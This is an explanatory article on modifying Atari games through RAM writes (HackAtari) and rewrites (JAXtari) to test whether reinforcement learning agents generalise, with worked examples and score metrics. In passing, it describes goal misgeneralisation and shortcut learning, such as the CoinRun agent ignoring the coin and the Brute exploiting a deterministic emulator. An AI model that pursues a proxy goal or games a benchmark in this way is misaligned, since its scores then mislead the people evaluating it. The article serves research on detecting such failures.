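# Changing Atari games to test whether trained agents generalise or forget

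## How agents learn Atari games, and what a score leaves untested

Games for the Atari 2600, a home video game console released in 1977, are a standard test for reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Researchers usually run the games in the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), software from 2013 that emulates the console and lets a learning program, called the agent, play in place of a person. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues wrote in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) that the games appeal to researchers because they vary enough to require general competence, people find them challenging, and no researcher designed them with a particular learning method in mind.

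In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained one neural network design on seven games and beat a human expert on three. By 2020, agents had passed human scores on all the Atari games, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025). But those scores come from the same games the agents practised on, so they are poor evidence of how an agent would do if a game were slightly different. Researchers test this by altering the games. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) overwrites the emulated console's memory while the game runs. Its successor, *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), rewrites the games in code that anyone can edit.

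### Pong as a decision process

In Pong, two paddles knock a ball back and forth, and a player wins a point when the ball gets past the opponent's paddle. The agent controls one paddle and the game's program controls the other. At each step, the agent receives an observation (the picture on the screen), chooses an action (a joystick command) and receives a reward equal to the change in score: +1 for a point won, −1 for a point lost, and 0 otherwise. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the total reward.

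Researchers write such a game down as a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the current state and action settle the odds of what comes next, with no need to look further back. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the process as a tuple of seven parts, which in a slightly different order reads:

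M = (S, A, T, R, O, φ, p)

- S is the set of states. A state is everything that determines how the game goes on. For an Atari game this is in effect the console's 128 bytes of memory, since those bytes and the joystick input are enough to work out the next state.
- A is the set of actions. The Farama Foundation's *Atari* documentation, which describes a widely used interface to the ALE, lists 18: do nothing, fire, move in one of eight directions, or move and fire together. Many of them have no effect in a given game.
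- T(s′ | s, a) is the transition rule, the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. In Pong it covers the flight of the ball and the behaviour of the opposing paddle.
- R(s, a, s′) is the reward rule, here the change in score.
- O is the set of possible observations, and φ is the observation rule, which turns a state into what the agent receives. In Pong φ draws the screen.
- p is the distribution of starting states.

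The game is partially observable because the agent sees the screen but not the game's memory. A single frame of Pong, for example, shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving.

The agent learns to maximise the return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. Researchers generally train with the discount but report the undiscounted score, because agents tend to play better when training favours scoring sooner.

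### The usual training setup

An Atari screen has 210 by 160 pixels in up to 128 colours and refreshes 60 times a second. That was more than Mnih and colleagues could comfortably feed to a network in 2013, so they turned each frame grey, shrank it, and cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels around the playing area. They then stacked the last four frames into one input so that the network could detect which way the ball was moving. The JAXtari experiments of October 2026 still use grey, stacked frames of 84 by 84. Because the frames are grey, a recoloured object appears to such an agent only as a lighter or darker one.

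Frame skipping reduces computation further. The agent chooses an action on every fourth frame, for example, and the emulator repeats it on the frames between, so the agent makes about 15 decisions per second of play. The four stacked frames are the ones on which the agent chooses an action, so they span about a fifth of a second.

The reward comes from the game's score, but most setups rescale it. Mnih and colleagues replaced every gain with +1 and every loss with −1 during training, so that the same learning parameters would suit all the games. This changes nothing in Pong, but in a game where some targets are worth far more than others, it removes the agent's reason to prefer the more valuable ones, a drawback the team acknowledged. Machado and colleagues warn more generally that in some games an agent can score well by repeating a loop of small rewards while ignoring what any human player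 would take to be the point.

The setup also includes sticky actions, which deliberately make the controls slightly unreliable. On each frame, there is some probability, normally 0.25, that the emulator repeats the previous command instead of the agent's latest one. The draws are independent, so a new command has a one in four chance of missing its first frame and a one in sixteen chance of missing the first two. Blüml and colleagues follow this convention, with a frame skip of four and 200 million frames of training per game, or about 38 days of continuous play.

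Four learning algorithms recur in the experiments on altered games. DQN (deep Q-network), from Mnih and colleagues, trains a network to estimate the future reward each possible action would bring, and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) introduced C51, which estimates how likely each of 51 possible returns is, whereas DQN estimates only their average. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), adjusts the policy directly and removes the incentive to change it very far in any one update. IMPALA, from 2018, also adjusts the policy directly, but plays many copies of the game at once. In the comparison by Blüml and colleagues, IMPALA also has a more complex network than the other three, so any advantage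 it shows there could come from the network rather than the algorithm.

### What a high score can hide

An agent that consistently wins at Pong may have learned to judge where the ball is going, or it may have memorised a sequence of joystick moves that happens to win. Memorisation could work in the early ALE because the console had no source of randomness and every game began in the same state, so the same moves always led to the same result.

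Machado and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an algorithm they named the Brute. It keeps a tree of every sequence of moves and screens it has encountered, replays the best one found so far, and occasionally tries a random move to find a better one. In a game without chance, one visit to a branch is enough to measure its value. The Brute beat DQN on two of five games, scoring 1,432 points against 673 in Space Invaders and 6,909 against 3,501 in Asterix. When the team switched on sticky actions, the Brute fell to 148 points in Space Invaders and 308 in Asterix, while DQN scored 687 and 3,123. These results are the reason sticky actions became standard.

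Sticky actions expose an agent that ignores the screen, but not one that relies on the wrong part of it, because the colours, layout and object behaviour are the same as in training. Such an agent has learned a shortcut, a rule that earns reward in training by relying on a cue that merely accompanies the one that matters. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) includes examples from outside computing. In one, rats seemed to find their way through a maze by telling apart subtle shades of paint, despite their poor colour vision, but they were actually smelling the paint.

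Geirhos and colleagues also built a toy example that shows why more testing of the usual kind does not help. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but dropped to guessing when the shapes moved to other corners, because it had learned their positions and ignored their shapes. At least three rules fit the original pictures equally well (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and testing on more pictures of the same kind could not have shown which one the network was using.

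In Pong, too, the game moves the opposing paddle according to the height of the ball, so a policy that tracks that paddle can choose much the same moves as one that tracks the ball. Their scores on the original game might never differ. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the picture that most affect a network's decision, may not distinguish the two policies either. Delfosse and colleagues point out in the HackAtari paper that a map can mark the ball and both paddles as important without showing how the network uses them.

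Testing an agent on the original game therefore cannot show whether it generalises, yet for most of the ALE's history researchers tested agents only on the original games. Kirk and colleagues name Atari as a leading example of a benchmark that evaluates a policy on exactly the environment it trained in. They contrast this with the rest of machine learning, where separate training and test data are the norm.

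### Generalisation, wrong goals and forgetting

Generalisation is the ability to perform well in situations that did not appear in training. A child who learned to read from one typeface and can read a street sign in another has generalised. Researchers often measure generalisation by the gap between performance in training and performance in the test. Kirk and colleagues caution against relying on this gap alone, because a policy that plays at random in both has a gap of zero, and a test that is easier than the training can hide a real failure to generalise.

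A zero-shot test measures how well an agent generalises without further training. The agent plays the new version of the game with its network fixed and without having trained on any data from that version. A poor result does not show how quickly the agent would have recovered with some practice.

An agent can fail such a test by losing the ability to play well, or by playing skilfully towards the wrong goal. The second kind of failure is called goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent competently pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a case where an agent trained on a reward R collects little of R in a new environment, yet still acts capably and appears to be maximising some other reward R′. Their best-known example is CoinRun, a platform game in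 which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent avoided obstacles as well as before, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, stress that goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is entirely correct. They use the term only if the agent is still capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little tuning would get it to do the task. Otherwise they call it a capability failure. In one of their examples, an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert guide. When paired with a guide that took the wrong order, it kept following and collected penalties. When they instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which they do not count as goal misgeneralisation.

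The HackAtari paper treats shortcut learning in reinforcement learning as the same thing as goal misgeneralisation. Keeping the terms separate seems preferable for the Atari experiments, because an agent whose shortcut breaks may be helpless rather than pursuing a different goal. A low score alone does not show which has happened.

Forgetting is a loss of score on an earlier task caused by training on a later one. To measure forgetting, researchers test an agent on one game, train it on a second, and test it on the first again. A lower score in a zero-shot test is not forgetting, because the network has not changed between the two scores.

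### Changing one known thing

The altered games use a method called novelty injection. An experimenter changes only one thing in a game the agent knows, then compares the scores. Recolouring the ball, for example, changes the observation rule φ in the tuple but not T or R. If the agent's score then collapses, the new colour is the likely cause. Delfosse and colleagues call this "controlled novelty". Other benchmarks generate levels automatically, which tests generalisation broadly but changes many things at once. Kirk and colleagues argue that relying on generated levels alone limits how precise the research can be, and recommend combining them with factors that the experimenter controls.

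In reinforcement learning, "novelty" can also refer to situations an agent has rarely met. Some training methods give the agent a small extra reward, called an exploration bonus, for reaching them. The bonus changes what the agent seeks while it learns, but not the game. Novelty injection changes the game itself, and the agent gets no reward for encountering the change.

Even a single edit to a game can make scores from before and after it hard to compare. The JAXtari team warns that some modifications also change the objective, the difficulty or the best available strategy, so a lower score may reflect a harder game. Much of the argument over these experiments is about whether a given change left the task as easy as before.

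Researchers use the altered games to test whether an agent still plays well when objects look or move differently, or when what earns reward changes. They also examine whether an agent that fails an easier version had learned the wrong thing in the original game. By training agents on the altered versions, they can also test whether practice on easy versions helps with the full game, and how much an agent forgets of an old version while learning a new one.

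## Changing a game by writing to its memory

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) runs Atari games from their original machine code. The games' source code is proprietary, so a researcher who wants slower cars or a less active opponent cannot edit it. Blüml and colleagues conclude that the only practical way to alter games in the ALE is to overwrite the emulated console's random-access memory (RAM), which stores the game's current state.

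This is feasible because the memory is only 128 bytes, or cells, each holding a whole number from 0 to 255. The original programmers had to fit the positions of the moving objects, the score, the clock and the remaining lives into that space. If someone overwrites a cell between two steps, the game usually continues from the new value, because the old one isn't stored anywhere else.

The cells have no labels, though, and there are too many combinations to try them all. Machado and colleagues note that 1,024 bits of memory allow up to 2^1024 states. Before researchers could alter the games in a controlled way, someone had to find out what each cell does.

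### Finding out what each cell does

Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, labelled the memory of 22 games to test whether neural networks had picked up facts about a game from its screen, such as where the ball was. They needed the true answers for comparison. They found the relevant memory cells with the help of commented disassemblies, which are listings of a game's machine code as readable instructions, with notes on what each part does. Their software, AtariARI (Atari Annotated RAM Interface), labels 308 variables across the games. Pong has six: one for the position of each paddle, two for the ball and two for the score. Breakout has 35, mostly because of its many bricks.

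Knowing which memory cell holds an object's position is not always enough to locate the object on the screen. Some games store a position as an offset from an anchor point, and some pack an object's type, orientation and offset into a single byte. In *OCAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) judged that AtariARI gave all the necessary information about the objects in only 16 of its 22 games.

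OCAtari decodes the game's 128 memory cells into a list of objects, with the position, size and colour of each. To work out the decoding, its developers had people, random agents or DQN agents play the games while a simple vision program tracked the objects by colour. They then calculated how closely each cell correlated with each property of each object. They could also change a cell and watch what happened on the screen. OCAtari eventually covered more than 40 games, and reading objects from memory was on average 50 times faster than finding them in the picture.

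Changing a memory cell and watching the result is a more important test for altering games than correlation. Correlation identifies cells that follow an object, but those cells may not control it.

### Freeway and Pong

In Freeway, the first example in the HackAtari paper by Delfosse and colleagues, the player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic, and a collision sends it back towards the start. Memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the ten cars, so writing 0 into all of them turns every car black. Cells 33 to 43 control how the cars move, though the paper does not explain why there are eleven cells for ten cars. Writing the same number into all eleven gives the cars the same speed. In the resulting variation, Aligned Cars, five cars cross the screen together from left to right and the other five from right to left. Because colour and movement are stored in different cells, an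 experimenter can change either or both.

In Pong, cells 21 and 50 both contain the position of the opponent's paddle, and both change as it moves. Writing to cell 21 moves the paddle, but writing to cell 50 has no lasting effect, because the program does not use the new value and replaces it at the next step. The game evidently works from the value in cell 21 and recomputes the copy in cell 50.

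Other games may have no suitable memory cell. In *Toybox*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) watched the enemies in the maze game Amidar and concluded that they move in fixed loops, probably read from a table in the program. If so, moving an enemy has no lasting effect, because it jumps to the next position in the table one step later.

### HackAtari and the Lazy Enemy

HackAtari puts these findings to use. The HackAtari documentation describes it as a wrapper around OCAtari, meaning that it sits between the agent and the game, passes on the usual commands and makes its changes along the way. An experimenter can attach code, often called a hook, at three points:

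- **At every step.** The code overwrites cells throughout the game. It can hold a value constant, as when it keeps the submarine's oxygen full in Seaquest, or keep adding to one, as when a "wind" in Tennis pushes the ball up and to the right by three pixels at a time.
- **At reset.** The code changes the state once, as a new game begins. In Kangaroo, for example, it can start the player on a random floor.
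- **On the reward.** The code replaces the points the agent receives with some other reward, which it may calculate from the memory.

The best-known variation, Lazy Enemy Pong, uses the first hook. In the original game, the height of the opponent's paddle is a clue to the height of the ball. Lazy Enemy makes the opponent stand still from the moment it hits the ball until the agent hits it back. In the 2024 version, Delfosse and colleagues worked out the ball's direction by comparing its position at successive steps. Blüml and colleagues describe a simpler method, which reads the cell for the ball's horizontal speed. With that method, the variation comes down to a few lines:

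```
at reset:
    held = RAM[21]              # height of the opponent's paddle

at every step:
    if ball_speed_x > 0:        # ball moving towards the agent
        RAM[21] = held          # put the opponent's paddle back
    else:                       # ball moving towards the opponent
        held = RAM[21]          # let the paddle move; note its height
```

Suppose the opponent hits the ball with its paddle at height 90. The code stored the paddle's height at every step while the ball was approaching, so its last stored value is 90. After the hit, the ball's horizontal speed becomes positive, and the code writes 90 into cell 21 at every step, which undoes any movement the game has just made. When the agent returns the ball, the speed turns negative and the opponent plays normally again.

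When the agent has to return the ball, the variation removes the clue that the opponent's paddle provided. It leaves the ball's flight, the agent's controls and the scoring unchanged. PPO agents that beat the original opponent lost to the lazy one, which suggests that they had been relying on that clue.

HackAtari had 50 variations on 16 games in 2024 and more than 224 on more than 33 games by 2025. These totals depend on how variations are counted, since many have adjustable settings. For example, Freeway offers nine car colours, and in Pong the ball can drift in any of four directions at five strengths. The writes take almost no time, so, according to Blüml and colleagues, training and testing on a variation are as fast as on the original game.

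### What writing to memory cannot do

An experimenter can change only what the game keeps in RAM. The ladders in Kangaroo never move, so the game doesn't store their positions there, and writing to RAM can't move them. The same is true of the mazes in Ms. Pac-Man, as Delfosse and colleagues found when building OCAtari. HackAtari can switch the player to another of the game's existing mazes but cannot create a new one. Many alterations remove objects, such as the monkeys in Kangaroo, the barrels in Donkey Kong or the shields in Space Invaders.

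Writing to memory can also create states that the original game would never reach. For example, it can stop the oxygen in Seaquest from running down while the submarine is underwater, or keep the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man caged for the whole game. The original programmers had no reason to make such situations work, so researchers have to check that each variation is still playable.

Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO and C51 agents directly on some of the variations, and in most cases the agents improved. But the PPO agents still scored zero on Donkey Kong without barrels and Kangaroo without monkeys or coconuts. People scored much higher on these versions than on the originals, so the games still worked. Removing the dangers had made these games harder to learn from scratch, and the agents never came across a reward during training.

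It also removed the usual way for a game to end, so the team stopped a game once a player reached 50,000 points. In Donkey Kong, the human average on the variation was exactly 50,000 with no spread, so it reflects the cap and is a poor measure of how much the players could have scored.

### The games' own modes, and recolouring the screen

Many Atari games came with built-in variations. Switches on the console let players choose a game mode and a difficulty level, which could change how objects behaved or introduce new actions. Machado and colleagues added these options to the ALE in 2017 for all single-player modes. They called each combination of mode and difficulty a "flavor", and hoped these would help researchers study how learning carries over between closely related games.

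Experimenters can use a game's built-in modes without working out what its memory holds, and each mode is a complete game that its designers intended people to play. But the experimenter has to accept whatever the designers chose to change. The number of modes also varies between games. The Farama Foundation's documentation lists 16 for Space Invaders, 12 for Breakout, eight for Freeway and two for Pong, but only one for 26 of the 62 games. HackAtari includes the built-in options, but Blüml and colleagues note that some of them make the games harder, which is a drawback for testing whether an agent can cope with an easier game.

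Another option is to recolour each frame after the game has drawn it. HackAtari can replace any colour with any other in every ALE game, including games whose memory nobody has mapped. Recolouring cannot affect how the game behaves, so it tests only the agent's response to colour. But it is less precise about objects. In Pong, the opponent's paddle and the scores have the same colour, so a simple swap changes them all. Processing every frame is also slow. Delfosse and colleagues recommend recolouring for testing trained agents or building fixed datasets, and memory writes for training.

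### Rewriting the games

A researcher who needs to move a ladder can rewrite the game from scratch. Toybox did this for Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders. Its users can pause a game at any point, export the state as readable data, edit it and resume. In one test, Tosch and colleagues launched the ball in Breakout at 72 different angles, five degrees apart, to see whether a trained agent could handle directions it had never seen. Toybox also ran Breakout faster than the ALE did on the same laptop, at about 230,000 frames per second compared with 52,000.

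It is hard to know whether the copy is faithful. With no source code or formal specification, developers must infer the rules from play and from manuals, which contain mistakes. The Breakout manual, for example, mentions a row of bricks that does not exist. *ToyBox* (2018), an earlier paper on the system, called it nearly impossible to match the original physics "bug-for-bug", because so much of an Atari game is in hardware and lookup tables. Tosch and colleagues used a looser standard, training agents with three algorithms on both versions and checking that the scores and rankings were similar. They could not do this for Space Invaders because Toybox has only the first level.

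MinAtar, also from 2019, offers simplified games in the style of Atari so that researchers can run experiments quickly. These games do not closely resemble the originals, so an agent's score in MinAtar is not a score on the corresponding Atari game.

### JAXtari

JAXtari (2026) is a much larger rewrite, with 45 games. Its developers wrote the rules by hand in JAX, a Python library for fast numerical computing. Each game's state is a record with named entries, such as the ball's velocity, so nobody has to guess what a memory cell means. Delfosse and colleagues provide two ways to modify a game.

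An internal modification changes the rules before the computer compiles the game into fast code. It can alter a constant, swap a picture or replace a whole function. To remove the monkeys from Kangaroo, for example, a user replaces the function that controls them with one that does nothing. Internal modifications can also make changes that memory writes could not, such as centring the ladders, flipping their positions from left to right or adding a fourth ladder to each level.

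A post-step modification keeps the rules and edits the state after each step, much as HackAtari does. To remove the monkeys, the code switches them off again after each game update. This suits changes that don't need new rules, such as moving an object or ending the game early. Users can combine the two kinds of modification, and many come ready-made. For example, users can play Lazy Enemy Pong by passing one extra argument when they create the game. PPO agents trained on the unmodified JAXtari games scored lower on most of the modified versions, as agents had with HackAtari.

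The other advantage is speed. An ordinary Atari emulator runs on a computer's main processor, while the agent's network usually trains on a graphics processor (GPU), so data has to pass between the two throughout training. JAXtari runs both on the GPU, with thousands of copies of the game in parallel. PPO agents learning from pixels completed 100 million steps (400 million frames) in under an hour on a single GPU, with an average of 32 minutes over 15 games. The average fell to eight minutes when the agents received object data instead of pixels, because JAXtari didn't have to draw the screen.

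The JAXtari documentation gives no baseline for its claim of training "up to 16,000x faster". In the paper's more informative comparison, JAXtari with pixels ran on average about five times as many steps per second as two fast parallel versions of the ALE.

### How close JAXtari is to the originals

The JAXtari team checked its games in four stages:

1. A language model reads the ALE documentation and the original manuals, and writes a specification of the game's actions, rules, scoring and endings.
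2. A second model matches each rule to the code that carries it out. It reports rules with no matching code, and code with no matching rule.
3. Human experts review the matches. Where the code does something that the specification does not mention, they play the original and the copy side by side to see whether the original does it too.
4. The team trains PPO agents on both versions with the same settings and compares how they learn.

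Frostbite shows why the third stage is useful. The player builds an igloo from 15 blocks by jumping across floating ice. Pressing the fire button reverses the direction of the ice but removes one block from the igloo. The second model found that the JAXtari code did not remove a block once the igloo was complete, although the specification made no exception for this case. Human players then tested the original game and found that a finished igloo did not lose blocks there either, so the code was right.

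The fourth stage shows only that the games pose similar learning problems. Across the 15 games the team compared, the learning curves had similar shapes and the final scores were of the same order of magnitude, but scores could still differ several times over. The developers do not promise bit-level equivalence, where the same inputs produce exactly the same game. Timing, collisions and rare events may differ slightly, and the two systems generate random numbers differently. The experiments also ran without the usual sticky actions, so their scores are not directly comparable with ALE results that use them.

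JAXtari also does not yet include all 57 games that researchers typically use, and it has no equivalent of the console's mode and difficulty switches. Of its 45 games, 22 have no ready-made modifications so far, including River Raid and Chopper Command, which HackAtari can alter.

Delfosse and colleagues warn that policies are too sensitive to small differences between JAXtari and the ALE to move directly from one to the other. An agent for a JAXtari experiment therefore has to train in JAXtari, and researchers who want to test the many existing ALE agents still have to change the games by writing to memory.

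## Four kinds of change and how each is tested

In HackAtari, Delfosse and colleagues sort their changes to the games into four categories: visual, dynamics, curriculum and reward. They describe each category by what a researcher could test or train with it. Three of the four each correspond to a part of the decision process M = (S, A, T, R, O, φ, p), which helps researchers interpret a low score.

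- Visual changes alter the observation rule φ, which turns the state of the game into a picture. The cars in Freeway turn black, for example, but drive as before. The aim is to catch networks that have tied particular pixel values to particular actions.
- Dynamics changes alter the transition rule T, which determines what happens next. Examples include a sideways drift of the ball in Breakout, gravity that pulls the player down the screen in Boxing, and faster projectiles in Carnival. Lazy Enemy Pong also belongs here.
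- Reward changes alter the reward rule R. In Skiing, the original game gives the agent one combined score at the end of a run, which makes the game hard to learn. A replacement rule of a few lines pays 100 points whenever the skier passes through a gate.

Curriculum is defined by how the changed games are used, while the other three kinds are defined by which part of the game changes. A curriculum is an ordered series of training tasks, usually from easier to harder. The paper's examples are Kangaroo without monkeys or coconuts, Seaquest without enemies or with unlimited oxygen, and Freeway with stopped cars. All of these change T. They become a curriculum only when someone trains an agent on them in a certain order, and a recoloured or rescored game could also be a stage in one. A HackAtari poster by Delfosse and colleagues describes the category in nearly this way, as using simplified games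 to raise the difficulty gradually.

The other three matches are approximate. Recolouring the cars in Freeway by writing to memory technically changes the state rather than φ, but it has the same effect as drawing the old state in new colours.

Changing T also affects what the agent sees, because a new rule can produce arrangements of objects that seldom or never came up in training. In Lazy Enemy Pong, for example, the ball can approach the agent at one height while the opposing paddle stands still at another. The HackAtari paper says that dynamics changes involve no shift in pixel values, but this is true only of the colours.

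Neither the set of actions A nor the starting distribution p has its own category. HackAtari counts starting on a random level, a change to p, as a dynamics change. JAXtari has a Pong modification that disables the fire button, which changes A. In One-Armed Boxing, the agent can still send every joystick command, but one of the boxer's arms no longer punches, so the modification changes T rather than A.

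### Variations that are hard to classify

The HackAtari paper classes switching to another maze in Ms. Pac-Man as a change in dynamics. New walls change which moves are possible, but they also change what appears on screen. An agent that does badly in the new maze may have memorised a route through the old one, or it may not recognise the new corridors. Testing the same agent on the old maze in new colours, which a JAXtari modification makes possible, would help to tell these explanations apart.

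An agent that cleared enough levels of the original game would reach the other mazes under the normal rules, so on a strict reading the variation changes only where the game starts. Delfosse and colleagues note that most agents train only on the first level, which is why the maze is new to them.

The label for a change can depend on the experiment, as with stopped cars in Freeway. Stopping the cars alters T. The 2024 paper lists this change under curriculum and uses it as the first stage of training. In 2025, Blüml and colleagues used a version of it to test agents that had trained only with moving cars.

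Removing the enemies from Seaquest leaves the scoring rule unchanged but removes most chances to score. The player normally earns points by shooting sharks and submarines, and without them can score only by rescuing six divers. PPO agents trained on this version in 2024 failed to learn it. In the 2025 tests, random play scored 0 on it, compared with 70 on the original. The change to T therefore has much the same effect as a change to R, because the behaviour that used to earn points no longer does.

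One Bank Heist variation changes T and R together by replacing two of the banks with police cars and giving 50 points for each robbery. Blüml and colleagues tested five pixel-based algorithms on it, and all scored 0. It is not clear from the scores alone which part of the change was responsible, but the new reward is unlikely to be the cause, since an agent that still robbed banks would have collected it.

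Visual changes can also make a game harder. HackAtari can make the cars in Freeway invisible, which leaves T and R unchanged but hides information the player needs. JAXtari can swap the colours of the enemies and the collectable items in Q\*bert. All the information is still on the screen, but a person who knew the original would probably run into the enemies at first. A visual change is a fair test of shortcuts only if the new picture is as informative as the old one and does not mislead the player.

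In the JAXtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues recommend finer labels that distinguish visual shifts, dynamics shifts, reward shifts, simplifications and harder variants. These labels replace curriculum with difficulty. They describe both which part of the game changed and whether the game became easier or harder, and each variation needs a label for both. In Breakout, for example, one ready-made modification fixes the paddle at size 40 and another at size 4. Both change the same property, but the large paddle makes the game easier, so a lower score with it is much harder to attribute to difficulty.

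The paper warns that some modifications change the objective, which applies most clearly to reward shifts. One Ms. Pac-Man modification removes the reward for pellets and multiplies the reward for eating ghosts. An agent that keeps collecting pellets will score badly, even though it learned the original game correctly.

### Four ways to run a test

The main test in all three papers is the zero-shot test, in which the agent's network stays fixed. It suits visual and dynamics changes, where the agent's original goal still applies.

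Zero-shot evaluation is a poor way to test adaptation to a new reward. The agents in these experiments choose actions from what they observe, which does not include the reward. If only the reward function changes, a fixed agent plays exactly as it did before, and the experimenter counts its points differently. The result measures how well the old behaviour serves the new objective. This can be useful, for instance to find out how often an agent punches monkeys in Kangaroo, but the agent has had no chance to learn that punching is now bad. The JAXtari paper nevertheless includes reward functions among the changes to test zero-shot.

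A second option is to train a new agent on the variation from scratch, with the same algorithm and the same amount of practice. Its score shows roughly how many points were available. In the 2024 experiments, PPO agents trained on the original Frostbite scored 313 there and 265 on a variation in which the ice blocks stay still. PPO agents trained on the variation scored 991 on it, so the first group missed most of the points available in the easier game, even though their score dropped only slightly.

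If the new agent also fails, the variation may be unplayable, or its rewards may be too rare for the algorithm to find, as in Seaquest without enemies.

The third option is continued training, in which a trained network keeps learning in a different version of the game. This shows how quickly the agent adapts and whether its earlier practice helps. The 2024 paper did this with Freeway. C51 agents failed to learn the full game when they had to choose an action on every frame, because they almost never reached the far side by chance. With the cars stopped, they found rewards in less than a million steps. The team trained agents on that version for seven million steps and then on the full game for three million, matching the ten million steps of an ordinary run.

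The fourth option also returns the agent to the earlier versions to measure forgetting. Without this step, a good final score in a run like the Freeway one shows that the agent learned the full game, but not whether it can still play the easy version.

| Kind of change | Part of the process | Suitable test | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | φ | Zero-shot | The agent depended on the old appearance, if the new picture is equally informative |
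| Dynamics | T | Zero-shot, with training from scratch as a check | The agent depended on something that the change removed, or the game became harder |
| Reward | R | Continued training, or training from scratch | The agent could not learn the new objective |
| Curriculum | Usually T, but the order of versions is what matters | Continued training, compared with equal practice on the full game; then a return to earlier versions | The easy versions did not help, or later training erased what they taught |

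### The agents and games in the evaluations

The 2024 evaluation used PPO and C51 agents, each trained three times from different random seeds (starting values for a program's random numbers). Training was short because the team wanted to compare robustness, not reach the best possible scores. The paper gives the training length as 10 million frames in some places and 10 million steps in others. With the usual frame skip of four, 10 million steps would be 40 million frames.

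The zero-shot results cover only PPO, tested on nine variations of eight games. Each score is an average over 30 episodes (complete games). The team stopped an episode after 100,000 frames or 50,000 points. At least three people played each game for comparison.

Blüml and colleagues ran a larger evaluation in 2025, on 17 games with one to four variations each. The paper's text gives the total as 30 in one place and 32 in another, and the full list has 32. They tested six algorithms that learn from pixels: DQN, C51, PPO, IMPALA and two newer variants of DQN. MDQN (Munchausen DQN) adds a term to the reward to make training more stable, and i-DQN (iterated DQN) learns a chain of value estimates, each used as the training target for the next. C51 agents were available for only 12 of the games.

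The team also tested several object-centric agents, which receive a list or map of the objects on the screen instead of raw pixels. All learned with PPO.

Most agents trained for 200 million frames on the original games, but the object-centric agents that receive masks or layered maps trained for only 40 million, so it is unfair to compare their raw scores directly with the others'. Each agent played 30 episodes of every version, ten with each of three seeds. Each episode began with up to 30 steps of doing nothing, to vary the starting position.

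The team trained the pixel-based PPO agents itself and downloaded the other five kinds from public collections. Differences between algorithms may therefore be partly due to how different groups trained the agents.

The paper is also inconsistent about whether only IMPALA has the more complex network, because an appendix describes the PPO agents as having an IMPALA-style network too. If the appendix is right, the network design is less likely to explain any advantage of IMPALA over PPO.

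To compare agents with people more closely, Blüml and colleagues chose 15 of the games, with one variation each, and had 128 participants play the same versions in an online study.

The 2026 JAXtari evaluation tested fewer kinds of agent, using only PPO on 15 games. It used three seeds, 10 million training steps and ten test episodes per seed.

### Averaging scores across games

Atari scores have very different scales. A perfect game of Pong ends at 21, while good agents score tens of thousands in Star Gunner. Researchers therefore often convert them to a human-normalised score:

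HNS = (A − R) / |H − R|

Here A is the agent's score, H is a human's and R is that of a player choosing actions at random. A value of 0 means the agent matches random play, and 1 means it matches the human. Blüml and colleagues take H from professional game testers, who averaged 14.6 in Pong. Random play scores −20.7. Their PPO agents scored 18, which gives 38.7 / 35.3, or 1.10. On Lazy Enemy Pong they scored −15, which gives 0.16.

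The professionals played only the original games, so a value above 1 on a variation does not mean the agent beat people at that variation. In Freeway with stopped cars, IMPALA made 35 crossings, a value of about 1.2 relative to the professionals' 29.6 on the original game. But ordinary participants in the 2025 study averaged 36 crossings with the cars stopped.

The 2025 and 2026 papers combine results using the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the values. Suppose an agent scores 0, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 40 in eight episodes. Leaving out the two lowest and two highest scores gives 3, 3, 4 and 4, so the interquartile mean is 3.5. The ordinary mean is 7.6, which is higher than seven of the eight scores.

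Blüml and colleagues first average the variations of each game, so that a game with four variations counts no more than a game with one. They then take the interquartile mean over all games and seeds. They calculate a 95% confidence interval by repeatedly drawing random samples from their results and measuring how much this mean varies.

The interquartile mean is less sensitive to outliers, but it can hide real failures. If an agent collapses completely in a few games and copes in the rest, the collapses may fall in the bottom quarter of scores, which the calculation leaves out, so the scores for individual games still matter.

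### Performance change

Performance change compares an agent's score on a variation with its own score on the original game, after subtracting random play from each:

PC = [(M_var − R_var) − (M_orig − R_orig)] / |M_orig − R_orig|

M is the agent's score and R is the score of random play, each measured on the variation or on the original. A value of 0 means the agent kept its whole margin over random play, −1 means it did no better than random play, and +1 means its margin doubled.

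For PPO in Pong, the score falls from 18 on the original to −15 against the lazy enemy. Random play scores −20.62 on both. The calculation is:

- Margin on the original: 18 − (−20.62) = 38.62
- Margin on the variation: −15 − (−20.62) = 5.62
- Performance change: (5.62 − 38.62) / 38.62 = −0.85

The agents therefore lost about 85% of their advantage over random play. Without subtracting the random-play score, the drop would be 183% of the original score, which isn't a useful figure because the lowest possible score in Pong is −21, not 0.

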